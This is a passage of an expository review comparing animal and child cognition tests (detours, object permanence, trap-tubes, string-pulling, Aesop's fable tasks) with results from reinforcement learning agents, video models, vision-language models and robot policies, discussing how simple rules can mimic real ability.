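| Opaque wall | Usually not | The agent loses time |
| Transparent wall or tunnel | Yes | The agent loses time |
| Death zone | Yes | The agent loses 1 point and the episode ends |

The empty arena is the control for whether the agent can move and will go to the food. An agent that gets round the opaque wall but not the transparent one can steer round obstacles, so it fails at the transparent wall because it can see the food or because it doesn't detect the wall. The reverse result would suggest that the agent steers well while the food is in view but doesn't search for food it can't see.

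A death zone penalises the direct approach, which the cylinder task doesn't. Some animal experiments also penalise it, using a clear panel with two swing doors. Pushing the door nearer the food knocks the food out of reach. The death zone is also practical for testing AI, because the agent can see it as a red patch. If an agent goes round death zones but keeps running into transparent walls, the collisions can't be due only to a general inability to leave the straight path.

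### Why an agent gets stuck at a transparent wall

In most simple training arenas, turning until the food is in the centre of the view and then moving forwards works extremely well, so a reinforcement learning agent learns to do this. At a transparent wall, this behaviour leaves the agent stopped with the food directly ahead. An agent without memory then keeps receiving almost the same input, so it keeps favouring the same action. Turning away would move the food to the edge of its view or out of sight, which in earlier training usually meant that it was doing worse.

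An agent that has learned to head straight for food can unlearn this only if it sometimes gets round a wall in its way and finds the food. Agents in training choose some of their actions at random, so this will happen fairly often with a short wall. A long wall requires many steps in an unrewarding direction, and an agent that moves at random is unlikely to take them all before it turns back towards the food.

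Crosby and colleagues' hand-written program simply steered towards the colours of food. In the 2019 competition, it passed 72.5% of the tests in simple Y-shaped mazes but none of the 45 detour tests. This is a good sign for the detour tests, because an agent that passes one must be doing more than heading for food.

An agent can pass some detour tasks by following a very simple rule. The newer heuristic agent in *The Animal-AI Environment* moves forwards and to a randomly chosen side whenever it gets stuck. It could easily get around one end of a short, flat wall this way, see a clear path and collect the food without planning anything. A U-shaped wall should be much harder for it, because each time it got out it would turn back towards the food and re-enter the U.

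### What agents and children scored

The competition entries did poorly on the detour tests. Entries that beat the hand-written program overall passed an average of 17.5% of the detour tests, compared with 76.3% of the Y-maze tests. The best detour score was 31.1%, or 14 of the 45 tests.

Agents also fell furthest behind children aged 6 to 10 on the static obstacles level. A randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child there only about 3% of the time, compared with 35% of the time for food retrieval. None of the 30 agents averaged a pass across the level's four tasks, while at least some of the children did. The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, matched children at the 12th and 4th percentiles on this level, well below their overall position at the 22nd.

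Only two of those four tasks were detours, and the agents' results differed between tasks in ways that a single score for the level doesn't show. The other two tasks required the agent to climb ramps. Ironbar passed both, while Trrrrr passed neither, even though its developer had rewarded it for moving upwards. In one detour task, the agents had to choose a way round a transparent barrier, and both did worse than the average child. In the other, a transparent maze shaped like an upside-down Y, Trrrrr did well and ironbar did badly.

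The generalisation level included two more detours, round fence-like barriers that the agents hadn't met in training. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* reports that Trrrrr passed when the food was inside the Y-shaped fence and failed when it started inside the fence itself. Dogs and goats tend to show the opposite pattern with V-shaped barriers, finding it easier to get out than to get in. One pass and one failure can't establish a pattern for Trrrrr, but an agent with a general ability to make detours should have passed both tests.

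The agents did better with death zones. Both ironbar and Trrrrr passed a task that made them zigzag around two of these zones to reach food, and both clearly beat the average child. So they could leave the straight path in at least some situations. They may have done better with death zones than with walls because touching a death zone gives an agent an immediate and unmistakable penalty to learn from, whereas pushing against a wall only wastes time. The children had to steer with arrow keys, which may explain why they did worse than the agents.

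*The Animal-AI Environment* reports that Dreamer-v3 beat random movement on four levels. The static-obstacles level wasn't one of them, even though the agent had practised one variant of every task in it. This is weak evidence about what the algorithm could learn, because its training schedule was poor in other ways.

All these results leave it unclear why the agents failed. The competition gave developers transparent walls to train with, but most didn't publish their training tasks, so it's unknown how much experience each agent had with such walls. Kabadayi and colleagues advise animal researchers to make sure that an animal knows it can't pass through a transparent barrier before using one to test restraint. By that standard, the competition results show that the agents were bad at detours, but not whether they lacked restraint, knowledge of transparent walls or the ability to find a route.

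The evidence is also limited, because the comparison with children uses only a handful of barrier tasks and most of the agents were reinforcement learning agents from 2019. We can't infer from their scores how a current language-model agent or robot would handle a transparent wall.

### Telling a planned detour from a lucky one

Köhler suggested looking at how the animal moves. He expected an animal that had worked out the solution to set off without hesitation and follow one smooth path to the food. An animal that succeeded by chance would zigzag in front of the fence and move smoothly only once it had passed the end and could see the food clearly. Researchers can measure the same difference in an AI agent from the arena's record of its path.

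The agent's first move is probably the most useful measure. Suppose a flat wall is 10 units wide, the agent starts 5 units in front of the wall's midpoint, and the food lies 5 units behind that midpoint. The shortest route begins with a turn of about 45 degrees, or seven or eight of the agent's 6-degree turns. An agent that heads for the food and reacts to the wall only after hitting it will first go straight ahead.

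The number of times the agent touches the wall also helps, but its interpretation depends on the agent's experience. A first touch may be how the agent discovers a transparent wall. If the agent still runs into the wall after touching it on many earlier trials, this looks more like a lack of restraint or a failure to learn.

Path length alone will show that an agent wandered for a long time, but it can easily fail to show that an agent bumped into the wall once and happened to turn the right way. In this example, the shortest route is about 14.1 units if the agent's own width is ignored. An agent that runs into the middle of the wall, follows it to one end and then goes to the food travels about 17.1 units, only 21% further.

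Even a good first move could be luck, so the experimenter should vary the layout, making one end of the wall much nearer than the other and switching which side it is on. An agent that picks sides at random will choose the shorter way about half the time, and will get ten layouts in a row right only once in 1,024 attempts. An agent could still succeed without planning by always steering for the nearest edge it can see. To rule that out, the experimenter could close off the nearer end with a second wall, so that the agent has to choose the longer way from the start.

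Another problem is that repeated practice can turn a detour into a habit. Thorndike found that chickens that had taken the same detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut he opened later. Dogs also often stick to a learned detour when a more direct path becomes available. An AI agent may have practised detours thousands of times, so a useful follow-up test is to open a gap in the wall and see whether the agent goes through it.

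## Object permanence tests: finding what has gone out of sight

Object permanence is the tendency to treat a hidden object as still being somewhere definite. The psychologist Jean Piaget studied it by hiding toys from his own young children and watching where they searched. He considered it the most basic form of object cognition, according to Cacchione and Rakoczy's (2017) review of research on how animals and infants think about objects. An agent may need object permanence to get around an opaque wall, because the food can go out of view on the way. Object permanence tests are meant to make the hiding the only difficult part.

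### Search tests, from easy to hard

The easiest kind of test is visible displacement. The experimenter hides an object under a cloth or behind a screen while the subject watches, then lets the subject look for it. Piaget described infants' progress as a series of stages. At the third, a baby will pull out a partly covered toy but give up on a completely covered one, and at the fourth it will search under the cover. Great apes, dogs and Eurasian jays can all find objects hidden this way.

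The A-not-B test checks whether infants can find a hidden object after getting used to finding it somewhere else. The experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. Infants between about 8 and 12 months old often reach for A anyway. Piaget thought these infants did not yet understand the toy as something separate from their own act of finding it. They may instead know where the toy is but be unable to suppress a movement that has just worked several times, which is why MacLean and colleagues could use the same test to measure self-control. A failure is therefore poor evidence that the subject lacks object permanence. A pass is more useful because it shows that the subject isn't simply searching where the object turned up before.

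Invisible displacement is the hardest of the three. The experimenter puts the toy in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there and brings the container out empty. The subject doesn't see the toy leave the container and has to infer where it is. Children usually manage this at 18 to 24 months. As of the mid-2000s, great apes were the only other animals that had convincingly passed.

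Dogs seemed to be an exception at first. In 1993, Gagnon and Doré reported that dogs searched accurately after the container came out empty. But in 2004, Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf found that dogs succeeded when the container ended up next to the right hiding place and failed when it ended up elsewhere. The dogs were apparently just searching next to the container. In the original layout this led them to the toy, so their success looked like an inference about a hidden object. The experimenter's position may also have helped them, much as von Osten's posture helped Hans.

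*Now You See It, Now You Don't* defends dogs' abilities, reporting that they can remember an object's place for a considerable time and can find the object in a simpler version of the test, in which the container moves with the object still inside. The simpler version requires less inference, though, because a dog can find the object just by keeping track of the container.

### Looking instead of searching

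A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may still expect it to be there, because searching also requires planning a reach and remembering the place while reaching. Psychologists therefore developed the violation-of-expectation test, in which infants only have to watch. The test relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that surprise them.

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen swinging back and forth through a half-turn, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then put a box in the screen's path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the other, the screen completed the half-turn as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second, impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with that movement, so novelty of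 movement can't explain the result.

Infants pass this test months before they search reliably. Perhaps they understand hidden objects early but can't yet act on that understanding. Or perhaps an expectation too weak to guide a reach is enough to make them look longer. Looking times alone can't show which explanation is right, and the same problem arises with AI systems that detect impossible events in videos but never have to find anything.

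Animals can take looking tests too. *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* reports that dogs show evidence of object permanence in a violation-of-expectation test. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* used looking behaviour to study whether chicks also register that a place is empty, which human infants seem to find harder than remembering that something is there.

### Chicks that had hardly seen anything hidden

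Newly hatched chicks are useful subjects because experimenters can control almost everything they have seen. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised each chick alone with a small object. Chicks become attached to such an object as they would to a mother hen, so the experimenters didn't need to motivate them with food. The chicks learned to rejoin the object after it moved behind one of two identical screens.

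In the test, the object disappeared and the chick faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, so that only one could be hiding it. The chicks tended to choose that one. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did just as well. Chiandetti and Vallortigara concluded that this kind of reasoning depends little on experience of handling objects or seeing them hidden. (Other researchers have since raised chicks in virtual worlds where nothing ever hides anything else.)

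*Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, says that two-day-old chicks master some aspects of Piaget's fourth stage of object permanence but not others. In some experiments, they had trouble predicting where a ball would end up from the direction it was moving before it disappeared. But chicks looking for prey seemed to use its direction of movement when a cage-mate was present. A chick's failure can therefore depend on its goal and whether a cage-mate is present, as well as on what it understands about hidden objects.

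### O-PIAAGETS and why its tasks come in pairs

*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022) introduced O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), a large set of object permanence tasks in the Animal-AI arena, modelled partly on the chick experiment. Most of the tests have control versions with a similar layout in which the food stays visible.

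Three families of task matter here:

- In the cup task, the agent watches food fall into one of three walled areas, the "cups", and has to climb the right ramp to get it. It can enter a cup but can't get out again, so its first choice is final.
- In the grid task, the agent stands on a large ramp and watches food fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. It must go to the right hole and drop in. In the control version, the holes are shallow enough for the food to remain visible.
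- In the chick task, food rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side and ends up behind a wall. The arena freezes the agent while this happens. In some versions, the lights go out while the food is still equally far from both sides and come back on once it is hidden.

An agent could solve the cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the food, which requires some memory but no understanding that the food still exists. This strategy fails in a chick task with a blackout because the agent last saw the food near the middle of the arena. To find it, the agent has to work out which way the food was rolling or which wall could be hiding it.

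The chick task has its own shortcut. If there is only one wall, or one wall is too low to hide the food, an agent can succeed by always going behind the largest wall. This rule does not help in the cup task, where the three walls are the same width, or in the grid task, which has no walls. An agent that relies on only one of these rules will therefore do well on one kind of task and badly on the other.

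An agent that combined both rules could still pass many tasks of both kinds. The best check for this is a chick task with two equal walls and a blackout, where neither rule works and only the direction of the roll gives the answer. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tried to detect such agents statistically, using simulated "fraudsters" that only appear to have object permanence.

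### Children, trained agents and simple rules

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these three families to compare children with AI agents. Of its 4,202 tasks, 1,830 hid the food. The rest were controls and basic tasks, such as climbing a ramp or going round a wall.

Thirty children aged 4 to 7 used a small hand-held controller to play in a Cambridge laboratory. They could repeat an 11-task tutorial as often as they liked before playing 38 tasks with hidden food. Half played the 38 tasks in one random order and half in the reverse order.

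There were ten trained agents, five using PPO and five using Dreamer-v3. The researchers gave each algorithm five training programmes:

1. The basic tasks, for 2 million steps.
2. The basic tasks and 300 of the controls, for 4 million.
3. The basic tasks and all the controls, for 8 million.
4. The basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hidden-food tasks, for 6 million.
5. The basic tasks, all the controls and 300 hidden-food tasks, for 10 million.

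Dreamer 3 is the Dreamer-v3 agent trained on the third programme. It had practised every control task but no hidden-food tasks, while Dreamer 4 had practised some of the hidden-food tasks.

For comparison, Voudouris and colleagues also tested five types of random agent and a heuristic agent like the one run on the Testbed, which headed for visible food but remembered nothing it had seen. They decided in advance that an agent would have to beat both the random and the heuristic agents to provide robust evidence of object permanence.

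The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the children and a selection of the agents.

| Player | Basic | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Heuristic agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
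| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO 3 | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The children did about as well with hidden food as with visible food. They did better on the hidden cup tasks than on the visible ones, but the difference wasn't significant and each child played only one visible cup task. Their overall pass rate rose from 68% among the four-year-olds to 86% among the seven-year-olds, although only three children were seven.

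No trained agent did nearly as well as the children at finding hidden food. Dreamer 4 did best of the trained agents on the hidden chick tasks, passing 25%, but it had practised some of them. Dreamer 3, which hadn't, passed only five fewer of the 126 tasks. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence.

### How much the failures say about hidden objects

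The heuristic agent passed 49% of the hidden chick tasks, which suggests that these tasks are fairly easy to pass without remembering anything. The agent steers round walls, so it will often come across the food behind one. It passed only 11% of the hidden cup tasks and 4% of the hidden grid tasks, where a wrong first choice was final. The children's 69% on the hidden grid tasks is therefore much stronger evidence of object permanence than their 68% on the hidden chick tasks.

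It also means the Dreamer agents' scores of 21% and 25% aren't evidence of memory. Both comfortably beat random movement, so they would look like a modest success if the researchers had compared them only with random agents.

The cup task provides almost no evidence about whether the trained agents have object permanence. An agent that always climbed one of the three ramps at random would get the food about a third of the time, if it was quick enough. Every trained agent did far worse than that. They also did badly when the food stayed visible, so hiding the food was not the only reason they failed.

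Dreamer 1, which trained only on the basic tasks, passed 80% of them. The four Dreamer agents that went on to train on other tasks passed between 9% and 18%, well below the score of an agent moving at random. They may have suffered from catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Dreamer 3 passed 70% of the visible grid tasks but only 18% of the basic ones, so some of its failures on hidden-food tasks may have had causes other than the food being hidden.

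The grid task gives the best evidence that hiding the food mattered. Dreamer 3 fell from 70% with visible food to 6% with hidden food. But it had practised all the visible tasks and none of the hidden ones, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the fall. Dreamer 1 is a fairer comparison because it had practised neither, and it fell from 44% to 4%. The random agents also fell, from 9% to 3%, so the hidden version must be harder in some way that doesn't involve memory, but their fall was much smaller than Dreamer 1's.

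So hidden food was an obstacle for at least some of these agents, and none gave good evidence of object permanence. The study doesn't rule out that PPO or Dreamer-v3 could learn it, and Voudouris and colleagues limited their conclusion to the settings and training programmes they used. They left analysis of the agents' paths for later.

### Surprise scores for video models

Many newer object permanence tests of AI are versions of the infant looking test for models that learn to predict video, and most of the newer tests don't involve an agent in an arena. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes the usual method, which replaces looking time with a measure of surprise, typically the model's prediction error. If the model has learned how objects behave, this measure should be higher for impossible videos than for possible ones. The model only has to predict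 the video and doesn't have to find the object.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,416 videos for such tests. The videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle. It can roll straight on only if there is no obstacle, and change direction only if there is one. Each movement therefore appears in both a possible and an impossible video, so a model can't pass just by rating one movement as unlikely.

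People judged 96% of the main set correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best video-prediction model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 58%. Bordes and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about videos, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56%. On the object permanence videos, people scored between 99% and 100%, and no model scored above 68%. The models' scores are inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times and reported the best run.

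The earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98% on the original IntPhys test, which used much simpler scenes, but only 54% on IntPhys 2. The new test uses more realistic scenes and moving cameras, and it hides objects for longer. Any of these changes could explain the drop.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's predictions include an object that has been hidden. They showed the model a ball, hid the part of the picture that contained it and let the model predict what was there. They then compared this prediction with the model's representations of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one without it.

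The medium-sized of three versions of the model favoured the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at the moment a moving ball disappeared, and in none about a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, this version favoured the scene with the ball 41% of the time on average. The result depended on how much of the surrounding picture the model could see. With 90% of the surrounding picture hidden, as in the model's original training, the same version kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

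Xie and Alanwar also tried a video version of the dogs' problem, in which a box closed over the ball and carried it along. Half a second after the box closed, V-JEPA 2's prediction favoured the ball in only 5% of scenes. The part of the model that processes the visible picture still held information about the box's contents, but the part that makes predictions hardly used it.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video model from NVIDIA, did better when the box stayed still. When the box moved, Cosmos predicted a ball more strongly than it did after a video of a box that had always been empty. But it predicted a ball just as strongly when the ball had left the picture while the box was closing. Its predictions apparently reflected that there was a ball in the scene, but not that the ball was in the box. Without the second control, this would have looked like success on invisible displacement.

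These experiments also cast doubt on surprise scores. Brief extra training on scenes with boxes made V-JEPA 2 predict that the ball would be in the box every time, and raised its score on the original IntPhys from 84% to 93%. But training on scenes where nothing moved raised the score to 94%. A higher IntPhys score therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at tracking hidden objects.

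*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) instead requires a model to generate the rest of a video. In some tasks, an object must reappear correctly after a period out of sight. This demands more of the model than a surprise score does, but the model still doesn't have to act on where the object is.

### The shell game

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps them around. This is a form of invisible displacement, with the cups as moving containers. In the computer versions, a vision-language model, which accepts images or video along with text, is shown the game and only has to give the ball's location, not lift a cup.

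Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, checked an existing collection of filmed cup games, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%. Some of the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the ball without following it. On games with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 31%, about the same as guessing.

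Liu and Lee then made their own videos without such clues. When nobody swapped the cups, most models were almost always correct. This meets the usual definition of object permanence, but the models only had to report where the ball was last visible, which also solves the O-PIAAGETS cup task. Accuracy dropped sharply after one swap, and after five swaps every model's accuracy was close to chance.

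Gemini 3 failed even some games without swaps. It often identified the right cup at first, then described a long series of swaps that hadn't happened and gave the wrong answer. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video, it was almost always right. So the failures came from describing the video incorrectly, not from losing track of a hidden ball.

By November 2026, the best models could play short shell games well. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, letting them reason in text before answering. When the cups were swapped five times, Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly for 96% of videos and GPT-6 Sol for 84%. With 16 swaps, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer immediately, it did no better than guessing, even with five swaps.

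The models can record the ball's position in their written reasoning, so they don't have to remember it any other way. Their errors may come from misperceiving the swaps or from updating the record incorrectly. *MET-Bench* (2025) helps separate these problems because it can show each swap as a still picture, with no movement to follow. GPT-6 Sol got 97% on games of 50 pictured swaps, better than on games of 16 filmed ones, so its main difficulty is probably with seeing movement. Claude Opus 5.5 got only 40% on the same pictured games, so it must have had another problem as well.

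Ye and colleagues think models have trouble answering immediately because they must combine each swap with the result of the previous one, and they have a fixed number of layers for doing so. When the researchers trained a small model on the game, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two additional swaps. After about ten swaps, the model ran out of layers. They then let each layer pass its result forward in time. The new version scored 91% on videos with 16 swaps without writing anything down, although it had trained on at most eight. This is good evidence that the original model's structure was part of the problem.

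### A-not-B with nothing hidden

*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) also adapts the A-not-B test for language models, using only text. Models see a series of example questions with two possible answers, where the correct answer is always A, and then get a question whose correct answer is B. The examples stand in for the times the infant found the toy at A, and choosing A again counts as the error.

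The largest effect was on Llama3-8b, a small model from Meta. After 25 examples with the pattern, its accuracy on maths questions was 6%, compared with 36% without the pattern. Even the 36% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The effect was generally smaller on larger models. Another small model, Qwen1.5-7b, did better on the maths questions when every example had the answer A, perhaps because it already tended to choose B.

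Newer models seem much less susceptible. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three example medical questions whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the next question was something else, they chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. Three examples create a weaker habit than 25, but three had been enough to lower Llama3-8b's maths score from 62% to 22%.

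The text version keeps only the part of the infant test that concerns breaking a habit, and it measures a judgement rather than an action. It has no object or hiding place, and the model doesn't have to search for anything, so none of this is evidence about object permanence.

### Robots that have to pick the right cup

Robot tests are the most similar to the original search tests because the robot has to act on what it saw. Many robots now run on vision-language-action policies, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these programs use only the current image, so they keep no information about objects that have gone out of view.

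In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) built 90 tasks for a simulated robot arm, 80 of which hide something the robot needs to remember. They trained a policy called π0.5, without any memory of earlier images, on 14 of the tasks, and it succeeded 21% of the time. In the seven tasks where it had to choose between a fixed number of objects, it succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts. A robot that handled the objects perfectly but chose at random would succeed about 35 times on average, so there was no sign that π0.5 used what it had seen earlier. Comparing it only with random movements, which succeeded once in 4,500 attempts, would have made it look far more capable.

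Robot policies with memory can play the shell game with real cups. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports a 75% success rate for one such policy. In *MemoryWAM* (2026), the best policy picked the right cup in 18 of 20 games, compared with 13 for a policy that kept its entire history. The full-history policy ran so slowly that it missed some of the swaps, a failure that can't occur when a model only answers questions about a finished video.

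Other memory tasks remain difficult for robots. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 49% success on sixteen simulated tasks and 62.5% on four real ones for a policy with two kinds of memory. Robots also seem to have trouble using memory on new tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding memory to a policy raised its success from 42% to 84% on five tasks it had trained on, and from 7% to 23% on 18 tasks it hadn't.

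## Causal reasoning tests: traps, strings and tools

In a causal reasoning test, the animal can usually see the food but can't reach it. The animal can get the food by moving it one way but will lose it by moving it another. The experimenter wants to know whether the animal can tell in advance which way will work.

### The trap-tube

In the best-known test, a horizontal transparent tube has a hole in the middle of its floor and a closed container, the trap, under the hole. The experimenter puts food in the tube next to the hole and gives the animal a stick, which it can push in from either end. Pushing from one end moves the food away from the hole and out of the tube, while pushing from the other end drops it into the trap. An animal that picks an end at random will succeed half the time.

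Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this problem to four capuchins that already knew how to push food out of a plain tube (*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, 1994). Over 140 trials each, three of the four performed at chance. Chimpanzees did little better. Only two performed well above chance in Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi's *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees* (1995).

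An animal that succeeds may just be following a simple rule. Because the food starts on one side of the hole, the correct end to insert the stick is always the one further from the food. Limongelli and colleagues ruled out this distance rule by moving the trap to one side and putting the food in the middle, and concluded that the two chimpanzees understood what the stick would do. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that the chimpanzees could have succeeded by always pushing the food away from the trap, without knowing what a trap does.

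The usual control for this is to turn the tube upside down. The trap now sticks up from the roof, so food can't fall into it and the animal can get the food out of either end. An animal that avoided the trap because food falls into it now has no reason to avoid it, but one following a fixed rule should keep doing so. In the early studies, animals that had passed the original test kept avoiding the trap, and many researchers took this as evidence that the animals had understood nothing about it.

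That conclusion was too strong, because an animal loses nothing by continuing to avoid a harmless trap. Adult humans also avoid it, even though they know that food doesn't fall upwards. It is also hard to interpret the behaviour of an animal that starts choosing ends at random, because it may have understood that the trap no longer works or may not have recognised it in its new position.

The stick was another source of difficulty. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) reviews several versions that made the task easier to carry out without changing what the animal had to know about traps. When the tube was wide enough for apes to pull the food as well as push it, nine out of ten preferred to pull. Three of them solved the problem, in 44 trials on average, and all three stopped avoiding the inverted trap. When chimpanzees could move the food with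 their fingers, all eight solved it. Many of the earlier failures therefore probably came from having to push food away with a stick.

### Two traps at once

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks* (2006), Amanda Seed and colleagues replaced the inverted tube with a better control. Their tube had two holes and a stick already in place, so a rook only had to choose which way to pull. They used three kinds of hole. A closed trap has a bottom and keeps the food, a covered hole has a disc across the top that food slides over, and an open hole lets food fall out of the tube.

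| Version | Holes | Other change | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed trap and covered hole | None | Over the covered hole |
| B | Closed trap and open hole | None | Into the open hole |
| C | Covered hole and open hole | Plugs block both ends of the tube | Into the open hole |
| D | Covered hole and open hole | The tube rests on the shelf | Over the covered hole |

Seven of the eight rooks learned to avoid the closed trap, in 30 to 140 trials. After learning version A or B, they solved the other immediately. They could have done this by recognising the closed trap, so the important tests were C and D, which don't contain one. C and D have the same pair of holes but opposite answers, so a bird with a fixed preference for either hole would pass only one of them.

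Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both C and D, and one solved both. That bird's success probably wasn't luck. If all seven were guessing, and each had a 5% chance of passing each version, the chance that at least one would pass both would be less than 2%.

Seed and colleagues report a similar pattern in chimpanzees, one of which passed both C and D. Children found the problems much easier. Four of eight two-and-a-half-year-olds and all eight three-and-a-half-year-olds solved the first problems, and eleven of these twelve then passed C and D.

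### From the tube to the table

Another way to check that an animal isn't following a rule based on appearance is to change the whole apparatus. In 2009, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave a trap-tube to six New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. Three learned to avoid the hole. They kept avoiding it when the experimenters removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole, but stopped when the tube was upside down.

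The crows then tried a trap table, a flat surface with two pieces of food, one behind a hole. It looks nothing like a tube, but the crow again has to avoid pulling food into a hole. The three crows that had solved the tube also solved the table, while the other three failed. Eight other crows, which had never seen the tube, all performed at chance on the table, so an inborn dislike of holes doesn't explain the three birds' success.

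Experience with the tube probably helped the three crows. They may instead have been unusually good at puzzles, but if half of all crows were that good, the chance that all eight newcomers would fail is 1 in 256. Six birds are too few to tell how common good solvers are.

The same three crows failed a test using a tube with two holes, only one of which had a base and could trap food. A bird that understood falling should have seen why the base mattered. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, concludes that the crows had learned something general about pulling food across holes but hadn't worked out that food falls.

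### Strings

In a string-pulling test, food hangs from a perch on a long string. A bird has to pull up some string with its beak, step on it to stop it from slipping back, and repeat this until it can reach the food. Some crows and parrots do this within seconds of first seeing the string, so some researchers have credited them with insight, meaning that the birds imagine the solution before they start.

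The rival explanation is perceptual feedback. A bird pulls at the string out of curiosity and sees the food come closer, which encourages it to pull again. It can build up the whole sequence this way without imagining the result.

*An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (Taylor, Medina and colleagues, 2010) compared these explanations by making the food harder to see. Four New Caledonian crows first did the ordinary task, and three got the food on their first trial and the fourth on its second. The experimenters then hung the string through a small hole in a board, so a crow could see the food only from directly above. The crows made ten times as many errors, and the share of pulls they followed with a step fell from 96% to 56%. Restricting their view should have made little difference if they had been relying on an imagined solution.

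Four crows with no experience of string-pulling also tried the version with the board, and either failed or solved it by trial and error. Another inexperienced group had a mirror beside the apparatus that showed the food from the side, and two of these crows did as well as the experienced birds. The mirror didn't make the string easier to handle, so the lack of a good view was probably a large part of the problem. These groups were very small, though. With four birds, the statistical test that Taylor and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if every bird changes in the same direction.

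An animal's choice between two strings is harder to explain by feedback when it has not yet pulled either. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* predicts that a bird that can imagine the effects of pulling should pick the string with food on it without trial and error. The kea, a parrot, failed this test. Ravens also have trouble when two strings cross. In one experiment, only one raven consistently chose the string attached to the meat over the string tied directly above it.

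Apes do better with broken strings. Seed and colleagues gave six chimpanzees and six bonobos a choice between an intact string and one with a gap. Five chimpanzees and three bonobos learned to choose the intact one. The experimenters also covered the middle of the strings with a lid and stuck a broken and an intact string on top, directly above the matching real ones. The apes saw almost the same cue as before, and the same choice won the food, but none of them solved this version in 100 trials.

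The apes' failure with the lid suggests that it mattered to them whether the gap was in the string they were pulling. If they had only associated the sight of a gap with losing the food, they should have learned both versions. Young children also did much worse with the lid.

### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery turned this into an experiment with rooks that had already learned to drop stones, but not into water. The rooks used stones to raise a floating worm. They came to prefer large stones to small ones and water to sawdust, and tended to reach for the worm only when it was close enough.

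In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows six versions of the task. Six crows took part in the first two versions and four in the last two. In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, published the same year, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues repeated and altered the tests with another group, using four to six birds in each. The table gives the percentage of drops in which the crows used the better tube or object.

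| Choice | Better option | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | Water | 76 | 74 |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | 88 | 85 |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | 89 | 95 |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | Narrow | 39 | 64 |
| Narrow tube with low water or wide tube with high water | Wide | 87 | 79 |
| U-tube, hidden connection | Connected tube | 49 | 47 |
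| U-tube, visible connection | Connected tube | – | 44 |

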